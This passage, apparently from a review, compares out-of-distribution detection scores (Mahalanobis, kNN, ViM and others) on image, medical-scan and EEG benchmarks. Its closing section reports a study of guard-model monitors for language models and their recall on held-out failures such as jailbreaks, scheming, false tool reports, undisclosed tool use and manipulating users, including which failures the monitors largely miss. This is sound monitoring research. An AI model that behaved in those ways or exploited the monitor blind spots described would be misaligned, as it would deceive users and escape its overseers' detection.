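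Their results suggest this, though they do not state it. The unnormalised Mahalanobis distance fails almost completely on contrastive networks, with an FPR95 of about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on ImageNet in the table above. SSD+ had 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 figure is close to the Mahalanobis++ result on such networks.

The choice of OOD sets is also unlikely to explain why SSD+ did worse than the kNN distance. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, it also did worse on four harder sets, including CIFAR-100, where it accepted 45.5% of images and the kNN distance accepted 38.8%. On ImageNet, SSD+ accepted 57.2% of iNaturalist and 36.4% of Textures, compared with 30.2% and 15.6% for the kNN distance. Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis++ and the kNN distance tied on far-OOD data with a contrastive ResNet-50 of similar accuracy. If Mahalanobis++ had trailed by as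 much as SSD+ did on iNaturalist and Textures, it would have had to beat the kNN distance by nearly 50 points on OpenImages-O to tie.

The covariance estimate is another possible cause. Sun and colleagues say that SSD+ fits a Gaussian to each class, but not whether the classes share a covariance. On ImageNet, with 2,048 coordinates and about 1,300 images per class, separate covariances would be singular. This would explain why SSD+ was 24.8 points behind on ImageNet but only 5.5 points behind on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images for 512 coordinates. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that Gaussian classes become less plausible as the complexity of the data and the number of classes grow. But Mahalanobis++ also models 1,000 Gaussian classes, and it matched the kNN distance on a similar network.

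Müller and Hein also tested SSD+, using a ResNet-50 with 700 epochs of contrastive training. Its FPR95 was between 65.7% and 67.8%, depending on the number of clusters. These SSD+ results are probably for NINCO, because the figures given for comparison match their NINCO results. On NINCO, a similar contrastive ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 65.8% with the kNN distance and 59.6% with Mahalanobis++. SSD+ with a shared covariance may therefore do about as well as the kNN distance.

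### Differences between networks

Müller and Hein tested six versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in pretraining and fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues also used this architecture.

| ViT-B/16 version | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg, with extra pretraining | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Augreg, ImageNet only | 49.6% | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Original recipe | 30.9% | 27.5% | 38.6% |
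| Augreg, changed fine-tuning | 54.2% | 38.2% | 47.5% |
| MIIL recipe | 47.1% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| CLIP pretraining | 43.2% | 28.1% | 35.6% |

The unnormalised Mahalanobis distance does better than the kNN distance on the first three ViTs but worse on the last three. A comparison on one ViT could therefore favour either estimate, even with the same architecture and OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ does better than the kNN distance on all six.

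Pretraining can matter more than the choice between the two estimates. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.7% with the kNN distance and 44.6% with Mahalanobis++. A version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, had 37.2% and 24.3%, so the kNN distance on the pretrained model did better than Mahalanobis++ on the model trained only on ImageNet. Pretraining also helped with noise and plain colours. With Mahalanobis++, the pretrained model passed all 17 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' simple tests, while the other model failed 15.

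Part of this benefit may come from overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD sets, since a category absent from ImageNet's 1,000 classes can still appear in the pretraining data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier raise this concern about their own pretrained ViT, for which they did not fully check the overlap.

The choice of k may also have worsened the kNN distance's results. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000 for every model, the value that Sun and colleagues chose for a ResNet-50, but other networks may need a different value.

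Another result suggests that the kNN distance gained little from its flexibility on these models. Müller and Hein tested a cosine score, which compares the direction of an embedding with one reference vector per class. On NINCO, it had a lower FPR95 than the kNN distance on all 44 models, even though it uses 1,000 reference vectors rather than more than a million. Mahalanobis++ beat the cosine score on 42 models. Neither score uses the embedding's length, but Mahalanobis++ accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction.

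### Output-based scores and hybrids

Scores based on a network's output need no stored embeddings or covariance matrix. The energy score, for example, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so it is high when at least one class score is high. Unlike softmax confidence, it rises when all the class scores rise by the same amount. GEN measures how evenly the output probabilities are spread over the most likely classes.

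Hybrid scores combine the model's output with the position of the embedding. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training embeddings, so an input counts as typical only if it has both high class scores and close neighbours. NECO multiplies the highest class score by the share of the embedding's length that lies in the main directions of the training data.

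ViM, or virtual-logit matching, adds an extra class that stands for "none of the above". It works as follows:

1. Shift the training embeddings by a constant vector and find the directions that capture most of their squared length.
2. For a new input, compute the length r of the part of its shifted embedding that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply r by a constant α to get the score of the extra class. The constant makes this score equal, on average over the training data, to the highest ordinary class score.
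4. Apply softmax to all the scores and use the probability of the extra class as the OOD score.

For the aeroplane that scored 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", if αr = 4, the probability of the extra class is e⁴/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁴), or 12%. If r is twice as large, αr = 8 and the probability rises to 88%. ViM can therefore flag an input that has a high class score but an unusual embedding. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it gives every direction outside the main ones the same weight.

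The table gives average FPR95 for these scores over the 44 models, with the kNN distance and Mahalanobis++ for comparison.

| Score | Information used | Near | Far | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output | 65.6% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Energy | Output | 64.0% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| GEN | Output | 60.5% | 32.3% | 43.6% |
| NNGuide | Both | 63.9% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| NECO | Both | 59.9% | 36.7% | 46.0% |
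| ViM | Both | 62.7% | 28.1% | 41.9% |
| kNN | Embedding | 69.5% | 35.1% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Embedding | 52.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |

The kNN distance did worse than softmax confidence, the simplest score in the table, on near-OOD data, but did better by 8.9 points on far-OOD data. This may be because an unfamiliar breed of animal can land close to the training embeddings even when the network splits its output between several known breeds. A texture can land far from the training data and still get a high score for one class. NNGuide did better on average than both the kNN distance and the energy score, which suggests that those two scores contain different information.

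On average, ViM performed about as well as the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance and 7 points worse than Mahalanobis++. It beat Mahalanobis++ on some models, for example by 3.2 points on a small DeiT3.

Mahalanobis++ was the best score on 30 of the 44 models, its relative version was best on another six, and other scores were best on the remaining eight. The oddest of those eight is the contrastive ResNet-50, where the best score was ASH, which removes small activations before the network computes its class scores. ASH had an FPR95 of 40.6% on that model but averaged 90.7% over all 44, so a score's average is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular network.

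The evaluation metric can also change the ranking. On the standard ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues tested, the kNN distance had a better FPR95 than the energy score (54.7% compared with 58.4%) but a worse AUROC (84.4% compared with 86.2%).

### Rankings by architecture and shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined how detector rankings change with the architecture and the kind of shift. They trained a VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT. Their training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with broader class labels, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They sorted OOD sets into near, mid and far by distances between CLIP embeddings, so the grouping did not depend on how well any detector performed.

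Their main metric, AUGRC, evaluates the detector and classifier as one system. It measures the share of inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over thresholds. An accepted OOD input always counts as wrong. For the OOD tests, they left out in-distribution images that the classifier mislabelled, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a score's result.

For each condition, they used statistical tests to find the group of scores that they could not reliably tell apart from the best, rather than naming a single winner.

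| Shift | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum class score, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

fDBD uses the distance from an embedding to the boundaries between classes, and CTM uses the angle between an embedding and the classifier's weights for each class. GradNorm measures how strongly the classifier's weights would respond to an input. Kernel PCA fits a curved surface to the training embeddings and measures how far a new embedding lies from it.

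Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the Mahalanobis distance but did not list it among the leading scores for either architecture. They did not test the plain kNN distance or Mahalanobis++, so we cannot tell from their study which of the two estimates is better. Of the scores they tested, NNGuide is the closest to the kNN distance, but it also uses the network's output.

The paper relates the results to neural collapse. On TinyImageNet, the VGG-13's embeddings were close to collapse, and scores based on class directions or neighbours did well. The ViT's embeddings were further from collapse, and those scores lost their advantage. The two networks also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse.

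Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose each score's settings to optimise AUGRC, and they note that another metric could change which scores do best.

### ID images in the OOD sets

Besides making detectors look worse, ID images in an OOD set reduce the measured differences between them. Suppose a share c of an OOD set is really in-distribution, and the detector accepts 95% of those images, as it does with other ID images. Then

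measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 95%

If half the out-of-distribution test set is actually in-distribution, a detector with a true FPR95 of 10% has a measured FPR95 of 52.5%, and one with a true FPR95 of 30% has a measured FPR95 of 62.5%. The gap between the two detectors shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. Even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%.

ImageNet objects in the test images could have a large effect on the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues. They used subsets of Places and SUN whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's, but these categories are kinds of scene, and a photograph labelled "bedroom" can still contain a lamp or another ImageNet object. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the clear cases they inspected. If the same were true of all the Places images, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with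 ImageNet objects and rejected all the others would have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The kNN distance had an FPR95 of 59.2% there with the contrastive network. The calculation is rough, because a small lamp may not make the embedding of a bedroom photograph similar to that of an ImageNet image.

In-distribution images mislabelled as out-of-distribution can change the ranking of two scores only if one score rejects more of them than the other, because the benchmark counts those rejections as correct.

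NINCO avoids most of this problem because Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from it. Müller and Hein note that most of the other OOD sets in their benchmark still contain some. The table gives average FPR95 on NINCO over the 44 models.

| Score | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|
| kNN | 61.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 58.9% |
| ViM | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% |
| GEN | 52.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% |
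| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% |

Mahalanobis++ leads the kNN distance by 18.6 points here and by 14.6 points on SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set. Cleaning may have contributed to the wider gap, but the two sets also contain different objects. Either way, contaminated test sets do not explain the lead.

The lowest FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%, for Mahalanobis++ on a large ConvNeXtV2. The kNN distance had 38.7% on the same model.

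### How the predictions from theory hold up

In theory, the tied Gaussian should do best when classes are close to Gaussian and have similar covariances. The augreg ViTs with extra pretraining fit this well. In the base-size version, class variances hardly differed from the shared covariance, and the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance beat the kNN distance by 28.6 points. In the large version, the margin was 29.6 points.

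The prediction does not hold among the other ten models for which Müller and Hein measured the mismatch in variance. For a ConvNeXtV2-B without extra pretraining, the mismatch was 0.22 and the Mahalanobis distance outperformed the kNN distance by 7.1 points. But for the ViT with CLIP pretraining, the mismatch was smaller, at 0.17, and the kNN distance was better by 7.6 points. A good fit seems to help the Mahalanobis distance, but a moderately poor fit does not show which estimate will perform better.

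The evidence was stronger for the prediction that the kNN distance would do relatively worse as the classes became more Gaussian. The kNN distance beat the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance on nine of the 44 models. With normalised embeddings, which usually fit a Gaussian better, the Mahalanobis distance won on all nine. The kNN results did not change because they already used normalised embeddings.

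The tied Gaussian should also do well when OOD inputs deviate in directions where the training data barely vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that house-number images do this on a CIFAR-10 network. Sun and colleagues found that, on their standard CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted about a third as many house-number images as the kNN distance. They did not measure the directions in which these images deviated, so their result is only indirect support.

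The benchmarks provide less evidence about sample size. On ImageNet, a tied covariance with 2,048 coordinates has about 625 training images per coordinate, so sampling noise should barely affect it. A more flexible Gaussian mixture, which Müller and Hein also fitted to normalised embeddings, had an average FPR95 of 56.3%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. This fits the prediction that flexible Gaussian models run short of data first, although the mixture may have done worse for other reasons. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance still detected OOD images well when they trained the network on fewer images, but they did not test the kNN distance. None of these studies compared the two estimates while varying only the number of training examples.

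Theory also predicted that both estimates would miss the same inputs when a network maps OOD images into the middle of the ID embeddings. Both do badly on SSB-hard, where the average FPR95 is 77.5% for the kNN distance and 62.9% for Mahalanobis++. These averages do not show whether the two estimates miss the same images, or whether any score computed from those embeddings could have detected them.

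## Experiments that measure the errors no distance can remove

A distance score can fail to detect an OOD image for two reasons. The embedding may contain no trace of what makes the image different, or it may contain the difference while the score gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues designed experiments to measure how much error comes from each. They argue that a distance score, however well one measures the distance, shows only whether an embedding is far from the training embeddings, not whether the input came from another distribution.

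They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. The last of these sets, introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), contains photographs from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, in categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000.

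### Separating the embedding's errors from the score's

For each network and OOD set, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ID embeddings from OOD embeddings, then measured its AUROC on held-out embeddings. They call this classifier the oracle and use its AUROC as a proxy for the best that any score could achieve with the embedding. They attribute the remaining error, 100% minus the oracle's AUROC, to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible.

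In a second experiment, they used the OOD data to choose the features for the Mahalanobis distance. They ran PCA on the ID and OOD embeddings together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. They attribute the improvement over the ordinary distance to the removal of irrelevant features.

Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 75%, the distance with chosen components 87%, and the linear oracle 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 8 are due to indistinguishable features and 12 to irrelevant ones, which leaves 5 unexplained. In the real experiments, choosing the components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the two transformers, it brought the AUROC almost up to the oracle's, so the embeddings contained useful differences that noise obscured in the ordinary distance. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the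 two sets cleanly.

The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they use only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but about the same or worse for the transformers. The distance with chosen components beat both on every network.

This comparison may overstate how much one needs to know about the OOD data, because it omitted Mahalanobis++, which uses normalisation to reduce errors on most ImageNet models without any OOD examples. Normalisation might close part of the gap that Li and colleagues measured.

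### Components that help on one OOD set and hurt on another

The chosen components did not transfer between OOD sets. On ViT-S/16, using the top 32 components of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined made the Mahalanobis distance better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but much worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

A simple model can produce both effects. Suppose the ID embeddings form one Gaussian with 512 coordinates, and the OOD embeddings have the same spread but a mean five standard deviations away in a single direction. A linear oracle learns that direction and has an AUROC of nearly 100%. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up noise from the other 511 directions and gets about 71%. With only 32 directions, it gets about 96% if they include the shifted one and 50%, which is chance, if they don't. A selection of directions that works well for one kind of OOD input can therefore be useless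 for another.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version for Gaussian data. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on how many standard deviations separate the ID and OOD means, but not on the direction of the difference. A score fitted only to ID data, whether Mahalanobis or kNN distance, cannot give that direction extra weight because the fit uses no information about it.

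Training on examples of OOD data helps only if they resemble the OOD data that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, plus an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but worked poorly for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

### Is the oracle's error really irreducible?

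A linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary. Suppose ID embeddings cluster around 0 on a line, and OOD embeddings cluster equally around −5 and 5. No single cut-off separates the groups, so a linear oracle has an AUROC of about 50%. Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, the irreducible error would be about 50 points, even though the distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly.

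The highest achievable AUROC is that of the density ratio, which a linear oracle may not reach. Some of the oracle's held-out error may also come from having too few labelled examples. A high oracle score is therefore good evidence that the embedding contains the difference, but a low score is weaker evidence that it does not. Training a non-linear oracle on the same embeddings would help check this.

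The oracle's successes are easier to interpret. Balachandran fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. A linear oracle on the embeddings had an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and kNN distances had 63.5%, so both distances missed differences that the embedding contained. On far-OOD sets, the better distance had an AUROC between 75% and 100% across four networks, so the gap between it and the oracle was often small.

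A large gap between the oracle and the distances can also come from a badly built test. Balachandran noticed this when a test on scanned documents counted memos as OOD, although the network's training data included memos. Balachandran then repeated the mistake deliberately in 20 tests with CIFAR networks, labelling some training classes as OOD. The oracle's AUROC was at least 96% in every test, while the better of the two distances scored between 25% and 78%. When Balachandran removed the mislabelled classes from the data used to fit the distances, without retraining the networks, the better distance scored between 81% and 100%. The distances had correctly scored those classes as familiar in the original tests. An oracle can separate any two groups that differ, including two groups of training images, so its success does not show that either group is OOD.

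### A network that never learned about dogs

Li and colleagues illustrate indistinguishable features with a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The model classified 95% of test images correctly, but when dogs were used as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs almost completely covered the cats.

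Training did not require the network to tell cats from dogs. Fur and four legs are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, and a dog has both. Neither more photographs of cats, aeroplanes and trucks nor a better estimate of their density would change this.

But the plot shows only two directions, and dogs may differ from cats in other directions. House numbers differed from CIFAR-10 images in this way on Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. Running the linear oracle on the dogs would show whether the network discarded the difference or the distance did not detect it.

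*Beyond the Class Subspace* gives a related bound for nearest neighbours. If ID and OOD embeddings look alike in the directions that separate the classes and vary little in all other directions, their kNN distances have nearly the same distribution. This bound does not by itself rule out good detection, because it limits the absolute difference between the distances, and a tiny difference can give the right ranking if the distances vary even less among ID inputs.

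Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised classifier discards some information completely. Suppose every training image is an X-ray, and the features that mark it as an X-ray are independent of those that determine the diagnosis. The classifier minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the input, z the embedding and y the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the value of predicting the label. Keeping the X-ray features raises the first term, but it does nothing for the second because they are the same in every class. The best embedding therefore contains no information about them, and the classifier may treat a photograph of a cat as an ordinary X-ray. Real networks compress their inputs less thoroughly, so the theorem describes a tendency that may be weak in practice.

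### Can pretraining supply the missing features?

Li and colleagues tested whether larger models and broader training remove these errors. Broader training could help because a network that has seen many kinds of animals is likely to have features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if the detector's reference data contain only cats. The twelve models they tested ranged from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images.

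The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest model. The best of six practical scores was consistently worse than the oracle, and choosing components with knowledge of the OOD data closed much of the gap. Output-based scores also improved with scale but remained poor. With the best of four such scores, ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 44.8%.

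More recent results are more encouraging. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used three sizes of DINOv3, a newer model of the same kind. They fitted a single Gaussian to all the ID embeddings, without class labels or further training. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet-200 is a 200-category subset of ImageNet.

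| ID and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

The choice of score also mattered less on the largest model. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more complex score based on the density near each embedding. On the two ImageNet tasks, the average gap between them shrank from 9.3 points with the small model to 0.5 with the large one. This fits the view that the embedding is the main bottleneck, but also shows that a better network can ease that bottleneck considerably.

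These gains may be smaller for inputs unlike anything in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that softmax confidence became much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD in models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is where the ImageNet-OOD images come from. Accuracy on the ID task is also an unreliable guide to detection. Across the 54 models in that experiment, detection improved roughly in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, then varied more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that detection, averaged over 21 scores, first improved with accuracy and then got worse.

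Broad features can also be too coarse for a specialised task. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested detectors on narrow collections, such as satellite images, tissue samples and photographs of food. Some OOD images came from classes held out of the same collection, and others came from different collections. The table gives average AUROCs for a small pretrained DINOv2 model before and after fine-tuning on the ID classes.

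| Network and score | Held-out classes | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, kNN | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned, kNN | 75.8% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 75.9% | 93.4% |
| Pretrained kNN, then fine-tuned Mahalanobis | 76.1% | 99.0% |

The pretrained embeddings were almost always enough to detect images from another collection, but they were poor at detecting unfamiliar classes within the same one. Fine-tuning improved detection of unfamiliar classes and worsened detection of other collections. The last row uses both networks. The pretrained one rejects images that are far from the whole collection, and the fine-tuned one scores the rest. This removes most of the errors that fine-tuning introduced, so a system with two embeddings can avoid an error that is irreducible for one. Unfamiliar classes within a collection remain hard for all four detectors.

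### Which errors matter?

These experiments show that distance cannot reliably find every kind of OOD input, but a detector can still be useful. For example, a detector that reaches an AUROC of 99.0% on images from elsewhere, as in the tests on narrow collections, would help catch satellite pictures sent to a tissue classifier by mistake. Li and colleagues describe extensive pretraining as useful, though they deny that it resolves the mismatch between the two questions.

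Some missed OOD inputs also do no harm. If a classifier labels scans from a new hospital correctly, rejecting them only creates extra work. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a safety monitor should catch wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues agree that generalising is often better than flagging when an input's style changes but its label does not. They found that training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about outliers improved detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes by more than 10%.

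This defence does not cover the dogs, because a classifier that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks will mislabel every one of them.

Later papers have mostly built on the argument rather than disputed it. Balachandran calls the two sets of findings complementary, and *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the criticism that detectors treat uncertainty or feature distance as if it were a real difference between distributions. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input is OOD, which requires an assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

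It also requires a decision about which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each breed of dog is typically 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a density model that distinguishes breeds rates ordinary dogs as more anomalous than ordinary cats. That ranking is sensible for someone looking for rare breeds, but not for someone who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

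## Tests in medicine and in the monitoring of language models

In medicine, the differences from the training data that matter are often those that make a model fail. A 2024 study tested whether large Mahalanobis and kNN distances identified the MRI and CT scans on which four networks had outlined the liver badly. The researchers computed both distances from embeddings taken from each network's bottleneck, the middle layer where the network compresses a scan the most. On the raw features, and on features averaged over positions in the scan, the kNN distance did much better than the Mahalanobis distance and worked better with large embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance worked well once the researchers had reduced the number of dimensions with PCA or UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

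Sample size is a likely reason. Suppose a bottleneck has 768 features at each of 64 positions, or 49,152 coordinates, and there are 300 training scans. The covariance matrix then has 1.2 billion distinct entries and takes up about 10 GB, but it has no inverse because the scans vary in at most 299 directions. Averaging over positions leaves 768 coordinates, still more than the number of scans. Keeping 50 principal components leaves only 1,275 entries, which can be estimated from 300 scans. The kNN distance doesn't use a covariance matrix, so it avoids this problem with or without these reductions. PCA may also have helped by removing directions unrelated to failure, as it did when Li and colleagues chose components using OOD data.

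Embedding-based scores also did well in OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues with 14 datasets and 24 scores. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the embedding-based scores beat those based on output probabilities in most of its tests. One proposed explanation is that medical datasets have few classes and vary less than collections of photographs. Many scores that work on everyday photographs failed on medical images, and ViM gave inconsistent results. Changes in how an image was made were easier to detect than new classes.

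### Altered brain recordings

Medical data can also change when someone replaces a device or changes a setting. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* simulated such changes in EEGs, which record electrical activity from the scalp. One network classified recordings in the TUAB dataset as normal or abnormal, and another diagnosed dementia from the CAUEEG dataset. The table compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with that of the energy score, which uses only the network's output. Each cell gives the results for TUAB and then CAUEEG.

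| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages measured relative to a different electrode | 85.1% / 92.5% | 43.5% / 23.0% |
| All channels shuffled | 77.5% / 79.9% | 39.1% / 48.3% |
| Sampling rate doubled | 65.4% / 64.0% | 45.1% / 53.1% |
| High frequencies removed | 54.1% / 51.9% | 53.6% / 56.4% |
| Low frequencies removed | 28.5% / 15.3% | 68.4% / 79.2% |

Which score is better depends on the type of change. The Mahalanobis distance is clearly ahead in the first three rows and far behind in the last. The embeddings reflected the missing low frequencies, since the AUROC on CAUEEG would have been 84.7% if small distances had counted as anomalous. But nobody would know in advance to reverse the score, and reversing it would ruin detection of the changes in the first three rows. A two-sided test might catch both kinds of change, but the study did not apply one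 to these distances, and it did not test the kNN distance.

The researchers also trained a generative model on the recordings themselves, without diagnostic labels. One of the scores based on it detected all five changes, with an AUROC of at least 87% in every row, so the classifier's embeddings seem to have been a large part of the problem. To test the score in practice, the researchers mixed TUAB recordings with copies at twice the sampling rate, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%. Using the generative score to reject recordings restored accuracy to 80.7%, with the classifier answering on about half of the mixture. The Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 65.4% on that change, would presumably have helped much less.

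In a further experiment with other scores, detection improved more when the researchers added recordings from new people than when they added the same number of segments from people already in the training set. A hospital with thousands of recordings from a few dozen patients may therefore have less data for estimating typicality than the total suggests.

### Unforeseen failures of language models

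Developers of language models often use a guard model, a second model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. It learns from labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether an OOD score can catch failures that the guard model misses.

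Existing guard models are hard to test in this way because their developers trained them on vast collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a narrow set. They took prompts from a public dataset of conversations, had a language model write answers of varying harmfulness, and used another model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. This gave 85,164 conversations. They then tested the guard model on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training set. Another language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It usually flagged a few percent or fewer, and most of those flags were mistakes.

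Their Mahalanobis score uses one Gaussian. They ran the safe training conversations through the guard model, recorded the last layer's activations at the final token (the last word or piece of a word), and fitted a mean and covariance to them. A new conversation's score is its distance from that mean. They added this distance to the guard model's own score:

combined score = guard score + λ × Mahalanobis distance

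They chose the largest value of λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice required no examples of the seven held-out failures. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A related system, AdaptiveGuard, uses a class-conditional version of the distance, with a mean for each class instead of one for all safe conversations.

The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the monitor flagged, or its recall, using the language model Gemma 2 9B.

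| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Undisclosed use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming (reasoning that reveals a hidden harmful goal) | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
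| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

Recall improved for every kind of failure, but at least 91% of failures in each of the three kinds involving tools or code still went undetected. The reported averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already caught 90.8%. Average recall across only the seven held-out kinds rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

The gain appeared on all six language models that Feng and colleagues tried, ranging from 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points in the reported average. It depended heavily on the threshold. When they allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of safe conversations, adding the distance to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average recall by 1.2 points. At 2% it raised it by 12.2 points. (The same comparison gives 43.1% at the 1% threshold, slightly below the 44.8% in the main results.)

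The choice of activations mattered even more. Average recall was only 39.4% with the final token's activations from the original language model, before its training as a guard model, and 39.3% with the guard model's activations averaged over the whole conversation. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from using the guard model's activations at the final token, where it makes its safe-or-unsafe classification. Feng and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the useful information there.

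That training may also remove information. In a plot of the activations' main directions, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling answers lay along the same line, so the distance added little for them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had lost distinctions that its training did not require, much as the network trained on cats and trucks seemed to treat dogs as cats.

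They also report that the distance helped most with the failures furthest from the line, such as insecure code. This is true of relative gains, which are large when the starting point is close to zero. On Qwen2.5-32B, the model in the plot, recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks but only from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, so detection of insecure code remained unreliable even though it lay far from the line.

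Training on more kinds of failure often helped more than the distance did. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the guard model on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh. Average recall across the seven tests was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model plus the distance. For undisclosed tool use, the figures were 40.7% and 8.5%. Part of this advantage comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve tools. More varied training did not solve the problem either, since recall for insecure code remained at 1.9%.

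### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues measured how often their monitors flag conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. They translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and left the monitors' thresholds unchanged.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's rating of its own certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
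| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a conversation are under a language model. It gave most of the improvement in recall with about a ninth as many false alarms in Swahili. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation but fewer than 2% of the answers containing insecure code. A large distance is evidence that an input is novel, and the novel inputs in this case were mostly harmless.

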